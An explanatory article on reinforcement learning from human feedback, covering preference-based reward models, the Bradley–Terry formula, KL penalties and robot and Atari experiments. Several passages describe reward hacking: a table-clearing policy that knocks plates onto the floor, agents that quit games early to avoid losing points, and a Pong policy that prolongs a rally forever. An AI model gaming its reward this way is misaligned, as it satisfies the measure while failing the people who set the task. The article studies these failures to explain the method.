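# Reinforcement learning from human feedback in robotics and language models: the experiments that called for a theory

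## How does a machine learn from people's preferences?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine on people's judgments of its behaviour. Usually, a person compares two things the machine has done and picks the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the machine then practises until its behaviour scores well with the reward model. Researchers first worked on the idea in robotics and games, mostly under the name preference-based reinforcement learning. The newer name spread with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, but usage still varies. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that the 2017 paper many people cite as the start of RLHF used the older term.

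For language models, RLHF is now one of several stages of training. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a model initially trained on web text next imitates example answers, then learns from preferences, and increasingly also practises on mathematics or programming problems where software can check the result. Preference training covers what software cannot check, such as tone or the quality of a summary.

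### Policies, rewards and trajectories

Suppose a robot has to clear a table. Many times a second, it receives an observation (camera images, the angles of its joints) and sends an action (commands to its motors). The rule that picks the action is called the policy. It is usually a neural network, and it usually gives a probability to each possible action. The plates then move or slip, and the robot receives a new observation. A whole attempt, from the first observation to the last, is called a trajectory, and a short clip of it is called a segment.

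Ordinary reinforcement learning adds a reward, a number for each step that measures how well things are going. The return is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory, often with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones. The policy learns by trial and error. It acts and receives rewards, and an algorithm adjusts it to increase the average return.

The same vocabulary applies to text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. In one post, a twenty-year-old man asks for tips for his first ever date, a bike ride to the beach the next day. The language model is the policy. Given the post and the summary so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and choosing a token is an action. The trajectory is the post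 and the finished summary.

### Why a hand-written reward fails

For some tasks, the reward can be written in one line. Lambert gives the example of a thermostat that earns 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of its target and 0 otherwise. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks for which nobody knows how to construct a suitable reward, since it would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings. A programmer could try an approximation, such as one point for each object that disappears from the tabletop. But a plate knocked onto the floor would earn the same point as a plate put in the sink, and a policy that finds the quicker way to score will use it. This is called reward hacking. Kaufmann and colleagues collect other cases, including agents that gathered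 intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal and agents that left a game early to avoid losing points.

Summaries have a similar problem. The standard automatic measure, ROUGE, counts the overlap in wording between a summary and a human-written reference. The reference for the beach post leaves out the bicycles, so a summary gets no credit for the word "cycling", however useful it is to a reader. Stiennon and colleagues cite several studies in which ROUGE correlated poorly with human judgment. They also criticize training a model only to imitate human summaries, because the training objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and picking a different synonym.

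A person could also demonstrate the task, and there are established methods for copying a demonstration or inferring a reward from it. These methods are of little use when the person cannot do the task either. Few people could steer a many-jointed machine with an inhuman body through a backflip, though almost anyone can recognise one. A person could instead reward each step directly, but modern reinforcement learning uses hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which makes it impractical for a person to rate everything. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask the person about a small fraction of the behaviour and use a reward model to predict the rewards for the rest, an approach that almost all later work shares.

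### Why people compare instead of scoring

People have no fixed scale for scoring, so someone who gives the first summary of the morning a 7 may give a better one a 6 after lunch. Kaufmann and colleagues describe such feedback as lacking any grounding, which leaves the rater alone responsible for keeping scores consistent. In a comparison, the rater can judge each option against the other. Christiano and colleagues reported that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially when judging moving bodies. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) reported the same for text in early trials. They added that on artificial tasks, where they could check, comparisons were almost as useful as numerical scores.

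Human inconsistency is only part of the explanation. In one test, Christiano and colleagues replaced the person with a program that gave each clip's exact true score. On simulated robots, a reward model that learned from comparisons still worked much better than one that learned to reproduce the scores. They suspect the rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. On Atari video games, where they had reduced the rewards to little more than a plus or minus sign, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

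### From comparisons to a reward: the Bradley–Terry model

A comparison yields a choice, and reinforcement learning needs a number. The bridge between the two is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each option has a hidden reward, and that the probability of choosing one option over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. For two texts $y_1$ and $y_2$ that answer the same prompt $x$,

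$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability. Chess rating systems similarly turn the gap between two players' points into the chance that one beats the other.

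If the first summary has a reward of 2.0 and the second has a reward of 1.0, the difference is 1.0. Since $\sigma(1.0)$ is about 0.73, the model predicts that a person will choose the first summary about 73% of the time. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 5 gives 0.993.

Nobody observes the rewards, of course. They are the output of a neural network, and training has to find the settings of that network under which the choices people actually made come out as likely. The usual measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice:

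$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

The loss is $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31, if the person chose the first summary, and $-\log 0.27$, or about 1.31, if they chose the second. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss over the collected comparisons, which raises the rewards of chosen texts relative to those of rejected ones.

Adding 5 to both rewards makes them 7.0 and 6.0, but the difference is still 1.0, so neither the probability nor the loss changes. Comparisons therefore determine rewards only up to an added constant. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that for language models this constant may differ from prompt to prompt, since people only compare answers to the same prompt. If a summary of the beach post scores 1.5 and a summary of another post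 scores 0.9, we can't tell from the scores which summary is better. Practitioners choose a zero by convention. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the reward so that the untrained model's own texts received rewards with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and Stiennon and colleagues set the average reward of the human-written summaries to 0.

For a robot the options are segments, and the reward of a segment is the sum of the rewards of its steps. With observations $o_t$ and actions $a_t$ in two clips $A$ and $B$,

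$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t r(o_t^A, a_t^A) - \sum_t r(o_t^B, a_t^B)\Big).$$

Suppose clip $A$ has three steps with rewards 0.2, 0.3 and 1.5, and clip $B$ has three steps with rewards 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The sums are 2.0 and 1.0, so the probability that the person prefers $A$ is again 0.73. The person's answer depends only on the sums, so we can't tell from a single comparison that most of $A$'s reward came from its third step. The reward model has to learn that from many clips in which similar steps appear alongside different ones.

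Experimenters adapt the formula to the question they ask. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four texts, to get more information from each reading of the prompt, so their formula has four exponentials in the denominator instead of two. Christiano and colleagues let people declare a tie, which counts as half a vote for each clip. They also allowed for careless answers by assuming that one answer in ten is a coin flip. Under that assumption, the predicted probability never rises above 0.95, and a mistaken answer adds less to the loss. When someone picks the clip whose reward is lower by 5, the loss is about 2.9, compared with 5.0 under the plain formula.

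### The loop

The pieces fit together in a cycle.

1. The current policy produces behaviour: clips of a robot moving, or several summaries of each post.
2. People compare some of it.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons so far.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to earn a high score from the reward model.
5. The improved policy produces new behaviour, and the cycle starts again.

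Christiano and colleagues ran the parts at the same time, so the robot kept practising while people watched clips of one or two seconds. In work on language models, the reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, because judging a text requires understanding it. Engineers replace its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number.

Many experiments replace the person in step 2 with a program that knows the true reward and always picks the option with more of it. These synthetic labels are cheap, and the known reward lets researchers check exactly what the policy has learned. But people, unlike the program, get tired and change their minds, so these experiments provide little evidence of how well the method works with human labels.

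Experimenters differ over step 5. In offline data collection, people make all the comparisons before the policy is trained, and the cycle runs once. In online collection, people keep comparing new outputs as the policy changes. Offline collection is simpler to organise, but Ziegler and colleagues explain that the reward model is trained on texts from the original policy and must then score texts from a policy that may write quite differently. Some procedures fall in between, so the labels can mislead. Stiennon and colleagues call their procedure offline, but they alternated between collecting large batches of comparisons, some of them on the current policy's summaries, and retraining their models.

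### Keeping the policy close to where it started

The same weakness shows up inside step 4. A reward model is reliable, at best, for behaviour like the behaviour people compared, and an algorithm that searches for high scores has no reason to stay there. Work on language models therefore subtracts a penalty from the score. With $\pi$ for the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference policy, the model from which training began, the reward for a text becomes

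$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The logarithm measures how much more likely the text has become since training began. A log-ratio of 5 means that the new policy is about 150 times as likely to write the text as the reference policy was. If a summary with that log-ratio has a score of 1.5, and $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.5 and the remaining reward is 1.0. This is called the KL penalty because the log-ratio, averaged over the texts that the new policy writes, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

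The penalty also discourages the policy from writing the same few safe phrases every time. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge only the style of a passage, and also relied on the penalty to keep the passage coherent and on topic.

The best policy depends strongly on $\beta$. Chi and colleagues give an exact formula for the policy that maximises the penalised reward, which multiplies the reference probability of each text by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to write two summaries, with rewards 2.0 and 1.0. At $\beta = 1$, the best policy is 2.7 times as likely to write the first as the second. At $\beta = 0.1$, it is about 22,000 times as likely, although the people whose comparisons produced those rewards would have picked the second summary about one time in four. Direct preference optimisation (DPO)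 starts from the same formula and trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm used in most early work on language models. PPO collects a batch of behaviour from the current policy, then updates the policy over several passes through that batch, raising the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowering that of the others. It gives no further credit once an action's probability has moved too far from its old value (a ratio of 0.8 or 1.2 is a typical limit), which removes the incentive for a large change in any one update. This limit is separate from the KL penalty. It restrains each update relative to the policy just before it, so many small updates can still move the policy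 far from the reference.

### One choice or many steps

Robots and language models both use all of these methods, but they pose different problems, which affects both the experiments and the theory. A robot acts over many steps in a world it does not control. Each action changes what it will see next, so a clumsy grip in the first second can ruin the rest of the task. The robot has to try an action to find out what it leads to, and it often starts from a policy that moves at random.

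The problem is simpler for a language model that answers one prompt at a time. The prompt comes from a dataset, the model writes an answer, and the reward model scores it. Because the score covers the whole answer and the next prompt does not depend on it, the answer can count as one choice. Theorists call this setting a contextual bandit, after the slot machines ("one-armed bandits") a gambler must choose among; "contextual" means that the gambler gets some information, here the prompt, before each pull. Inside the algorithm, the answer is still a string of token choices. Stiennon and colleagues treated each token as a time step, but no reward arrived until the summary was complete. The model also starts from a policy that can already write. The simplification holds only for single answers, because in a long conversation, or when a model operates software, each action determines the situation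 at the next step, and the problem again has many steps.

The two settings also differ for the person making the comparison. Two summaries of the beach post start from the same text, while two clips of a robot generally start from different positions, as Christiano and colleagues point out. One clip may therefore look better because the robot happened to be upright when it began.

Researchers using this method must decide how many comparisons to collect, since people's time is limited, and which behaviours people should compare. A reward model trained only on clips of a robot lying on its back has little basis for scoring the robot's behaviour once it can stand. Theorists use the term coverage for how well the compared behaviours represent those that the trained policy, or a good one, would produce. The method also uses Bradley and Terry's formula, which assumes that people's choices reflect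 a single number for each option and that their errors become rarer as the gap between two numbers grows, at the rate given by the logistic function. Only data from people can test these assumptions.

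## What did robots learn from preferences without deep networks?

Researchers who did without deep networks kept the number of comparisons small by restricting the form of the reward, usually to a weighted sum. Someone lists a few measurable properties of a trajectory, called features, such as its average speed or its distance from obstacles, and assumes that people judge the trajectory by those features alone. With features $\Phi_1,\dots,\Phi_d$ and weights $w_1,\dots,w_d$, the reward of a trajectory $\tau$ is

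$$R(\tau) = w_1\Phi_1(\tau) + \dots + w_d\Phi_d(\tau).$$

Learning then means finding the $d$ weights. If a person prefers trajectory $A$ to trajectory $B$, that rules out any weights that don't give $A$ the larger sum. With so few unknowns, a program can also calculate, before it shows anything to a person, how much each possible answer would narrow down the weights.

### Choosing which trajectories to compare

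Active query selection uses that calculation to choose each question. The program keeps a probability distribution over the weights, picks the pair of trajectories whose comparison should narrow it the most, and updates it after the person answers. In 2017, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues used this procedure to learn how people want a simulated car to drive. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021) later presented a software library for trying out such methods and developing new ones.

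Suppose a robot has to carry a cup across a room, and its owner cares about two features, speed and distance from obstacles, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Let the weight on speed be $w$ and the weight on distance be $1-w$. An impatient owner has a $w$ near 1, and a cautious owner has a $w$ near 0. At the start, the program treats every value of $w$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It can show the owner any two of these five trajectories:

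| Trajectory | Speed | Distance from obstacles | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.3 | $0.3 + 0.5w$ |
| B | 0.4 | 0.7 | $0.7 - 0.3w$ |
| C | 0.9 | 0.4 | $0.4 + 0.5w$ |
| D | 0.3 | 0.6 | $0.6 - 0.3w$ |
| E | 1.0 | 0.6 | $0.6 + 0.4w$ |

A scores higher than B when $w$ is above 0.5. This holds for half of the candidate values, so either answer rules out half of them. If the owner picks B, only values below 0.5 remain, and the next pair should split those in half. C and D do this, because C scores higher than D when $w$ is above 0.25. After ten answers that each halve the range, it would be about a thousandth of its original width.

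Other pairs are less useful to ask about. E is both faster than A and farther from obstacles, so it is preferred at every value of $w$ and the answer removes no candidates. E is preferred to B whenever $w$ is above one seventh, so the likelier answer removes only 14% of the candidates.

Owners make mistakes, so a program that discarded weights outright could discard the right ones after one wrong answer. Practical versions instead lower the probability of a value, using a model of human error such as the Bradley–Terry formula. If the rewards are ten times the scores in the table, an owner with $w = 0.2$ picks B over A with a probability of 0.92. At $w = 0.6$ the probability is 0.31, and at $w = 0.9$ it is 0.04. The program multiplies the current probability of each value of $w$ by the probability of the owner's answer at that value, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If a mistaken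 answer makes the right value improbable, later answers can raise its probability again.

Halving the candidates is a good way to learn the weights, but the owner wants a good trajectory, and the two aims can conflict. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, had the expert compare each new trajectory with the best one so far. They chose the new trajectory by the average score of whichever of the two turned out better:

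$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[\max(R_w(\tau_{\text{new}}),\, R_w(\tau_{\text{best}}))\big].$$

Suppose B is the best trajectory so far. Averaged over all values of $w$, the better of A and B scores 0.65, and the better of E and B scores 0.81. This rule therefore picks E, although the answer would probably remove fewer candidates. The exact average is impractical to compute with many features, so Akrour and colleagues replaced each side of the split with one representative set of weights. The approximation worked well on artificial data with 10 to 100 features, but random selection caught up as the number of features grew.

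### Simulated robots and simulated experts

The same group had begun with swarm robotics, in which many small robots carry out a task together. A reward for one member of a swarm is hard to write because the task concerns the whole group, and a person can hardly take a robot's place to demonstrate. An observer can still tell which of two attempts went better. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011) started from this fact. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag also wanted to do without a simulator and the features only a simulator could supply, such as the distance to an obstacle. Their program grouped similar sensor and motor readings from the robot's own log into clusters, and described each trajectory by the share of time the robot spent in each cluster. The reward was a weighted sum of those shares.

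They nonetheless ran the tests in a simulator, for reproducibility, and a program took the expert's place. In the first test, a robot with eight infrared sensors had to find its way through a maze. The sensors reached only 6 cm, so all places far from a wall looked alike. The program preferred the trajectory that came closer to the goal or reached it sooner. The robot reached the goal after demonstrating an average of 39 policies over 41 runs. A search that used the program's rankings directly, with no learned reward to filter out poor candidates, needed 140. In another test, two robots with the same policy had to explore an arena while staying close together, and the learned reward cut the number of demonstrations by a factor of about ten.

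Akrour and colleagues tested active selection on two standard control problems. In one, an underpowered car has to gather speed to climb out of a valley. In the other, the policy sets the dose of a cancer drug over twelve months, and the expert prefers the treatment that leaves the smallest sum of tumour size and toxicity. Again, a program simulated the expert. They compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with an expert's trajectory and infers a reward from it. Inverse reinforcement learning found the best policy after seven iterations for the car and two for the drug. APRIL, which had no demonstration, matched it on both problems after 15 rankings, each a yes-or-no answer.

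Experts in these experiments had to judge whole attempts. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli instead used pairs of short clips, most only about ten steps long, that start from the same state. They also did without a reward and kept a distribution over policies. Their model assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind and tends to prefer the clip closer to what that policy would have done. To find a useful query, the program drew two policies from the distribution and looked for a starting state from which they would behave differently. A second rule for choosing queries, about ten times slower to compute, estimated how much the answer to each candidate query would change the distribution.

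An automated expert answered the queries on four simulated tasks. On the car problem, 50 queries chosen by the slower rule did as well as more than 500 random ones. Many policies for the car behave almost identically, so the two clips in a random pair were often hard to tell apart. Selecting queries also helped a great deal in balancing a pole on a cart, but it made little difference on the other two tasks. For a two-link robot that swings up into a handstand, 25 random queries were enough. For riding a bicycle, Wilson and colleagues had restricted the starting states to near-balanced ones, where good policies are fairly common and easy to tell from bad ones by watching clips. If the bicycle had started out already falling over, the two clips would have looked similar whatever the policy.

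Comparing policies can also take more queries. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a review, describes a method that ranks policies against each other and needs more queries because it cannot reuse earlier preferences. In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) continued to learn a reward for trajectories, and reported needing fewer comparisons than Wilson's group on two of the same tasks. They needed two on average to balance the pole, against about 15 for the earlier method, and 15 to keep the bicycle upright, against about 20. They attribute the improvement on the bicycle to having only a fifth as many numbers to learn.

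These figures count only the expert's answers, not the 33,000 recorded steps that the program first used to estimate how the pole system moves. The learned reward had nine features, each a smooth bump over one region of the pole's angle and angular velocity, and the bump nearest the balanced position received the highest weight. The true reward was the fraction of time the pole was balanced, so one feature already came close to measuring success, and two answers were enough to find it.

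The 2014 experiments also included a real robot, the Nao, a humanoid 58 cm tall. It had to reach a target posture, such as a raised hand, by choosing among three actions. Over five runs, the robot needed an average of 10 comparisons when the program distinguished 13 postures and 24 when it distinguished 20. Akrour and colleagues conclude that people could teach simple behaviour in minutes.

One experiment on a grid of 25 squares separately varied how often the simulated user made mistakes and how often the program expected them. The user could make a mistake only when two trajectories had similar rewards, and mistakes became more likely as the gap shrank. When the program underestimated the user's reliability, the user made more mistakes, whatever that reliability was. This happened because the program learned more slowly and so kept showing poor trajectories that were hard to rank. Experiments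 with a fixed error rate would miss this effect, because the user would make mistakes equally often however hard the trajectories were to rank.

### Corrections, ratings and direct rewards

A comparison between two trajectories carries at most one bit of information, so some researchers asked people for more informative feedback. In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) had users correct the robot's proposed trajectory. The correction only had to be slightly better than the proposal, not the best possible movement. The test tasks came from a grocery checkout, where the right way to move an item depends on the item and on what is around it.

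*Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016), a later version of the work with the PR2 and Baxter robots, describes a cycle in which the robot ranks possible trajectories by their current scores and proposes the top one. The user either lets the robot carry it out or supplies a better one. A correction counts as a comparison in which the user's trajectory is preferred to the robot's, and the robot adjusts its weights.

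The simplest adjustment subtracts the proposed trajectory's features from the corrected trajectory's features and adds the result to the weights. Suppose the weights on speed and distance are both 0.5, and the robot with the cup proposes a trajectory with features 0.8 for speed and 0.3 for distance. The owner moves the path away from a lamp, which changes the features to 0.7 and 0.5. The differences are −0.1 and +0.2, so the new weights are 0.4 and 0.7, and the next proposal will keep farther from obstacles.

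Correcting a movement is harder for the user than comparing movements, because the user has to see how the movement could be better. The advantage, as Akrour and colleagues point out, is that the user takes over the search for new behaviour. A program that only collects rankings can get stuck on slight variants of a mediocre trajectory.

Ratings are another way to get more information from each answer. In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) used numerical scores to teach a robot to grasp objects. They cite a review by the psychologist George Miller, which estimated that people can convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits about a one-dimensional stimulus. That is enough to distinguish roughly 3 to 15 levels, compared with two for a comparison. The researchers accept that ratings are noisy and that people judge better in relative than in absolute terms, which is the usual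 argument for comparisons. Their method therefore treats each rating as the true reward plus a random error.

The reward model was a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and its uncertainty. The uncertainty grows as outcomes become less similar to those the expert has rated. When an outcome looked promising, the robot repeated the movement and requested a rating only if the uncertainty was large enough compared with the noise in the ratings. Most of the practice therefore needed no human attention.

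Daniel and colleagues paired this reward model with a policy search method that limits the KL divergence between successive policies. They chose this method partly because the reward model can predict rewards correctly only in regions that the robot has already visited. The KL penalty used in training language models has a similar purpose.

The robot also learned to grasp a pestle using a reward learned while grasping a box. In a longer version of the work, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2015) added a new rule for choosing queries and tested it on a real robot that had to swing up a pendulum.

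Other researchers let people reward a robot while it acts. In TAMER, a framework by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, a program learns to predict a person's feedback for each state and action. People react with a delay, so the program spreads each signal over the last few actions, according to Akrour and colleagues. In 2011, Patrick Pilarski and colleagues trained the controller of a prosthetic arm with rewards that came directly from a person. Because this feedback applies to particular moments, it shows where mistakes happened more precisely than a judgement of a whole trajectory does. But the person has to watch the robot practise.

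### Comfort in an exoskeleton

A program can stand in for the expert only when somebody can write down what the expert wants, and no formula exists for how comfortable a walk feels in an exoskeleton, a motorised frame that moves the wearer's legs. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2019) describes a user study with the Atalante, an exoskeleton for walking without crutches. An algorithm called CoSpar used the wearers' preferences to choose from a library of gaits that engineers had computed in advance. Every gait in the library was already a way of walking, so CoSpar had to learn only which one a person liked. It narrowed the library to compact regions of gaits that the users in the study preferred.

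A library of gaits becomes unwieldy as the number of adjustable parameters grows. Six parameters with ten settings each would give a million gaits. Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) addressed this problem in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*. Their algorithm, LineCoSpar, looks for a better gait along one line through the parameter space, then repeats the search along another. They tested it in simulation and in trials with people, and report that it needed few samples.

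These trials also showed that wearers' preferences corresponded to objective measures of how dynamic a gait was, but the function that best described those preferences differed from person to person. A single set of weights fitted to everyone's answers would therefore suit some wearers less well than weights fitted to their own. Experiments with simulated experts could not have revealed this, because the experimenter chooses the experts' preferences.

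### Guarantees, and the choice of features

Simple rewards also make proofs possible. For learning from corrections, Jain and colleagues bounded the regret, or how far the proposed trajectories fall short of the best ones over the whole period of learning. Their bound shrinks with the number of rounds at the same rate as the bounds for algorithms that receive optimal demonstrations. Slight improvements from a user who never shows the best trajectory are therefore nearly as useful in the long run as perfect demonstrations, up to a constant factor. Theorists later also proved regret bounds for learning from comparisons.

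Some of the early guarantees covered much less. Akrour and colleagues proved that their 2011 method converges on a toy problem, a chain of $N$ states in which the goal is to reach the right-hand end, but the proof does not extend to the maze. In each round on the chain, the method has a probability of at least $1/(eN)$, or about 4% for ten states, of generating a policy that gets exactly one state farther. Once that policy exists, the method selects it.

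Even a strong guarantee holds only if the features capture what the person cares about. Suppose the owner of the cup-carrying robot also minds spilled coffee. If two trajectories have the same speed and the same distance from obstacles, they receive the same score at every value of $w$, even if the robot turns the cup upside down in one of them, so more comparisons cannot teach the robot to keep the cup upright. And if the cup tends to tilt when the robot moves fast, the owner's answers will lower the weight on speed, and the robot will carry even an empty cup slowly.

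Features can also contain the right information in a form that makes learning harder. The grid of 25 squares looks easier than the bicycle problem but took more comparisons, about 30. Akrour and colleagues attribute this to the features, which recorded the time spent on each square but not which squares were neighbours, so an answer that favoured one square gave no information about the square beside it. In the car problem, each trajectory ended when the car reached the hilltop, so the hilltop never appeared among the features. According to Akrour and colleagues, a suitable reward had to express the goal indirectly, with a negative weight on every other state, which made the task harder for inverse reinforcement learning.

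Daniel and colleagues assume that the features are known and do not address how to specify them. An engineer can usually name a few sensible candidates for a grasp or a swinging pole. This is harder for a backflip or a well-cleaned table, where the engineer faces much the same difficulty as in writing the reward by hand.

The obvious alternative was to derive the features from raw data. When Akrour and colleagues tried to predict the expert's rankings from the 121 weights of the robot's small neural network, they did no better than with no learned reward. A small change in those weights can turn a robot left instead of right at an obstacle and alter everything that follows. Clusters of sensor readings worked in the maze, but the number of clusters grows exponentially as they become finer, and grows faster when the readings vary in more independent ways. The readings from eight infrared sensors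 and two motors formed fewer than 1,000 clusters. Camera images would produce far more. Christiano and colleagues instead trained a deep network to compute the reward directly from the observations.

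## Can comparisons replace the reward in deep reinforcement learning?

With a deep network, nobody has to choose features, but the network has to learn far more from the answers. The learned reward that kept Akrour's pole balanced had nine weights. The networks that Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used for simulated robots had two layers of 64 units each, and therefore more than 4,000 adjustable numbers. In 2017, it was unclear whether a person could answer enough questions to train such a system. Christiano's group tested this on standard tasks whose true reward they knew, so they could compare the results with ordinary reinforcement learning.

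### Three processes at once

The policy was trained while people were still making comparisons and the reward model was still learning from them, so the policy's reward kept changing. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose algorithms that learn only from recent behaviour and soon discard experience scored under an outdated reward.

The reward model was the average of three networks, each trained on its own random sample of the answers. To choose its questions, the program drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, had each network predict the winner of each pair, and showed the person the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If the networks give a clip probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of winning, the pair is a good candidate. If all three give 0.5, the variance is zero and the program skips the pair.

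For the robots, a quarter of the comparisons showed a policy that still moved at random. The rate of comparisons then fell gradually, to half its starting value after two million frames. This gave the policy a usable reward early on and left some comparisons for behaviour it would discover later.

Christiano and colleagues also removed clues about the goal from the simulators. Normally, an attempt at walking ends when the robot falls, so a learning algorithm can learn that falling is bad without any comparisons. They replaced the early ending with a penalty in the true reward, which the policy could learn about only through comparisons. In the Atari games, they blacked out the score.

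### Seven hundred answers about robots

The eight robot tasks ranged from balancing a pendulum to running on four legs. Contractors received a short description of how to judge each task. For the two-legged walker, for example, the better clip was the one in which the body moved farther to the right, and height decided near-ties. Contractors could skip comparisons they found hard to judge, and each answer took three to five seconds. With 700 human answers per task, the policies performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, although training was less stable.

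Policies trained with 1,400 synthetic labels did slightly better on average than those trained with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suspect the learned reward was better shaped, meaning it gave credit for progress before the policy reached the goal. A reward model tends to assign a high value to whatever usually comes just before success.

Human answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task, except on the four-legged "ant", where they were clearly better. The instructions for the ant asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. This turned out to be a useful intermediate goal, so the benefit came partly from the person who wrote the instructions.

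These comparisons between human and synthetic labels are weak evidence. Each human result comes from a single run, while the synthetic results are averages of five. One of the researchers labelled two of the eight tasks, the cheetah and the reaching arm, because time was short. The true rewards were also simple enough that, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, a simpler reward model would have worked. They had to remove the penalty for large motor forces from those rewards because people can't see forces in a video. The robots were all simulated, so a fall did no damage and the policy could practise for as long as it needed.

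### Atari and the backflip

The seven Atari games were harder. The reward model had to work from the pixels. People answered 5,500 questions per game, which took about five hours. With synthetic labels, the policies came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Qbert, they also came close, but more slowly. On Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved a great deal but never matched it.

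People did about as well as the program or slightly worse, and their 5,500 answers often trained policies about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest that contractors made mistakes, disagreed with each other, and worked at an uneven pace, which could concentrate the labels in one narrow part of a game. On Qbert, the policy trained on human answers never cleared the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the racing game Enduro, human answers led to better driving than the true reward did. A policy that drives at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom earns any true reward, but people also gave credit for getting closer to the car ahead.

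All of these tests used tasks that already had a reward. Christiano and colleagues also tried the method where it would be needed, on tasks without one, and taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. After 900 queries, answered in less than an hour, it could flip, land upright and repeat. They used 800 queries to teach the cheetah to run on one leg and about 1,300 to teach the Enduro car to stay level with other cars. The researchers answered the queries themselves and judged the results by watching. The videos show that the method can produce such behaviour, but not how reliably it would do so for someone else.

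People compared less than 1% of the behaviour on which the policies trained. The researchers estimated that training on an Atari game cost about $25 for computing and $36 for human labour at the US minimum wage. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group but used less than ten times as much human time, because short clips are quick to judge.

### Removing one part at a time

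The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time and retrained with synthetic labels to find out which parts mattered. Performance suffered especially when they collected all the labels at the start. In Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but did not try to score, so the same rally went on forever. The labeled clips came from a policy that played at random, and the reward model captured only part of the true reward. As the policy improved, it reached situations that no label covered.

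Choosing questions by disagreement was less clearly useful, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random. Replacing clips with single frames hurt performance on the robot tasks, and matching the original results would have taken many more comparisons. Longer clips gave more information per answer but less per frame. People needed some time to understand what was happening in a clip, and after that, judging time grew in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers therefore looked for the shortest length at which this initial time no longer made up most of the judging time.

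### Demonstrations for games that random play cannot start

Comparisons can only rank behaviour the policy already produces. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game that requires exploration, random play scores almost nothing, so a person comparing clips of it finds none worth preferring. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, started with a few recorded games by an expert. The policy first imitated the recordings, then learned from the rewards of a model trained on comparisons. In one version, the program also generated comparisons by pairing clips of the early policy with clips of the expert and marking the expert's as better.

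Ibarz and colleagues tested nine games with between about 1,100 and 6,800 labels, most of them synthetic. Demonstrations plus comparisons outperformed imitation alone in every game except Private Eye, where the policy needed the automatic comparisons as well. Without demonstrations, the policy made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given result.

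Imitation often set a low standard. On Montezuma's Revenge, the best setup scored about 3,000 points, while the expert averaged 33,000. The policies surpassed the expert at Pong, winning by about 19 points where the expert had lost by an average of 8. They also surpassed the expert at Enduro, where the demonstrations were poor enough to hold the policy back.

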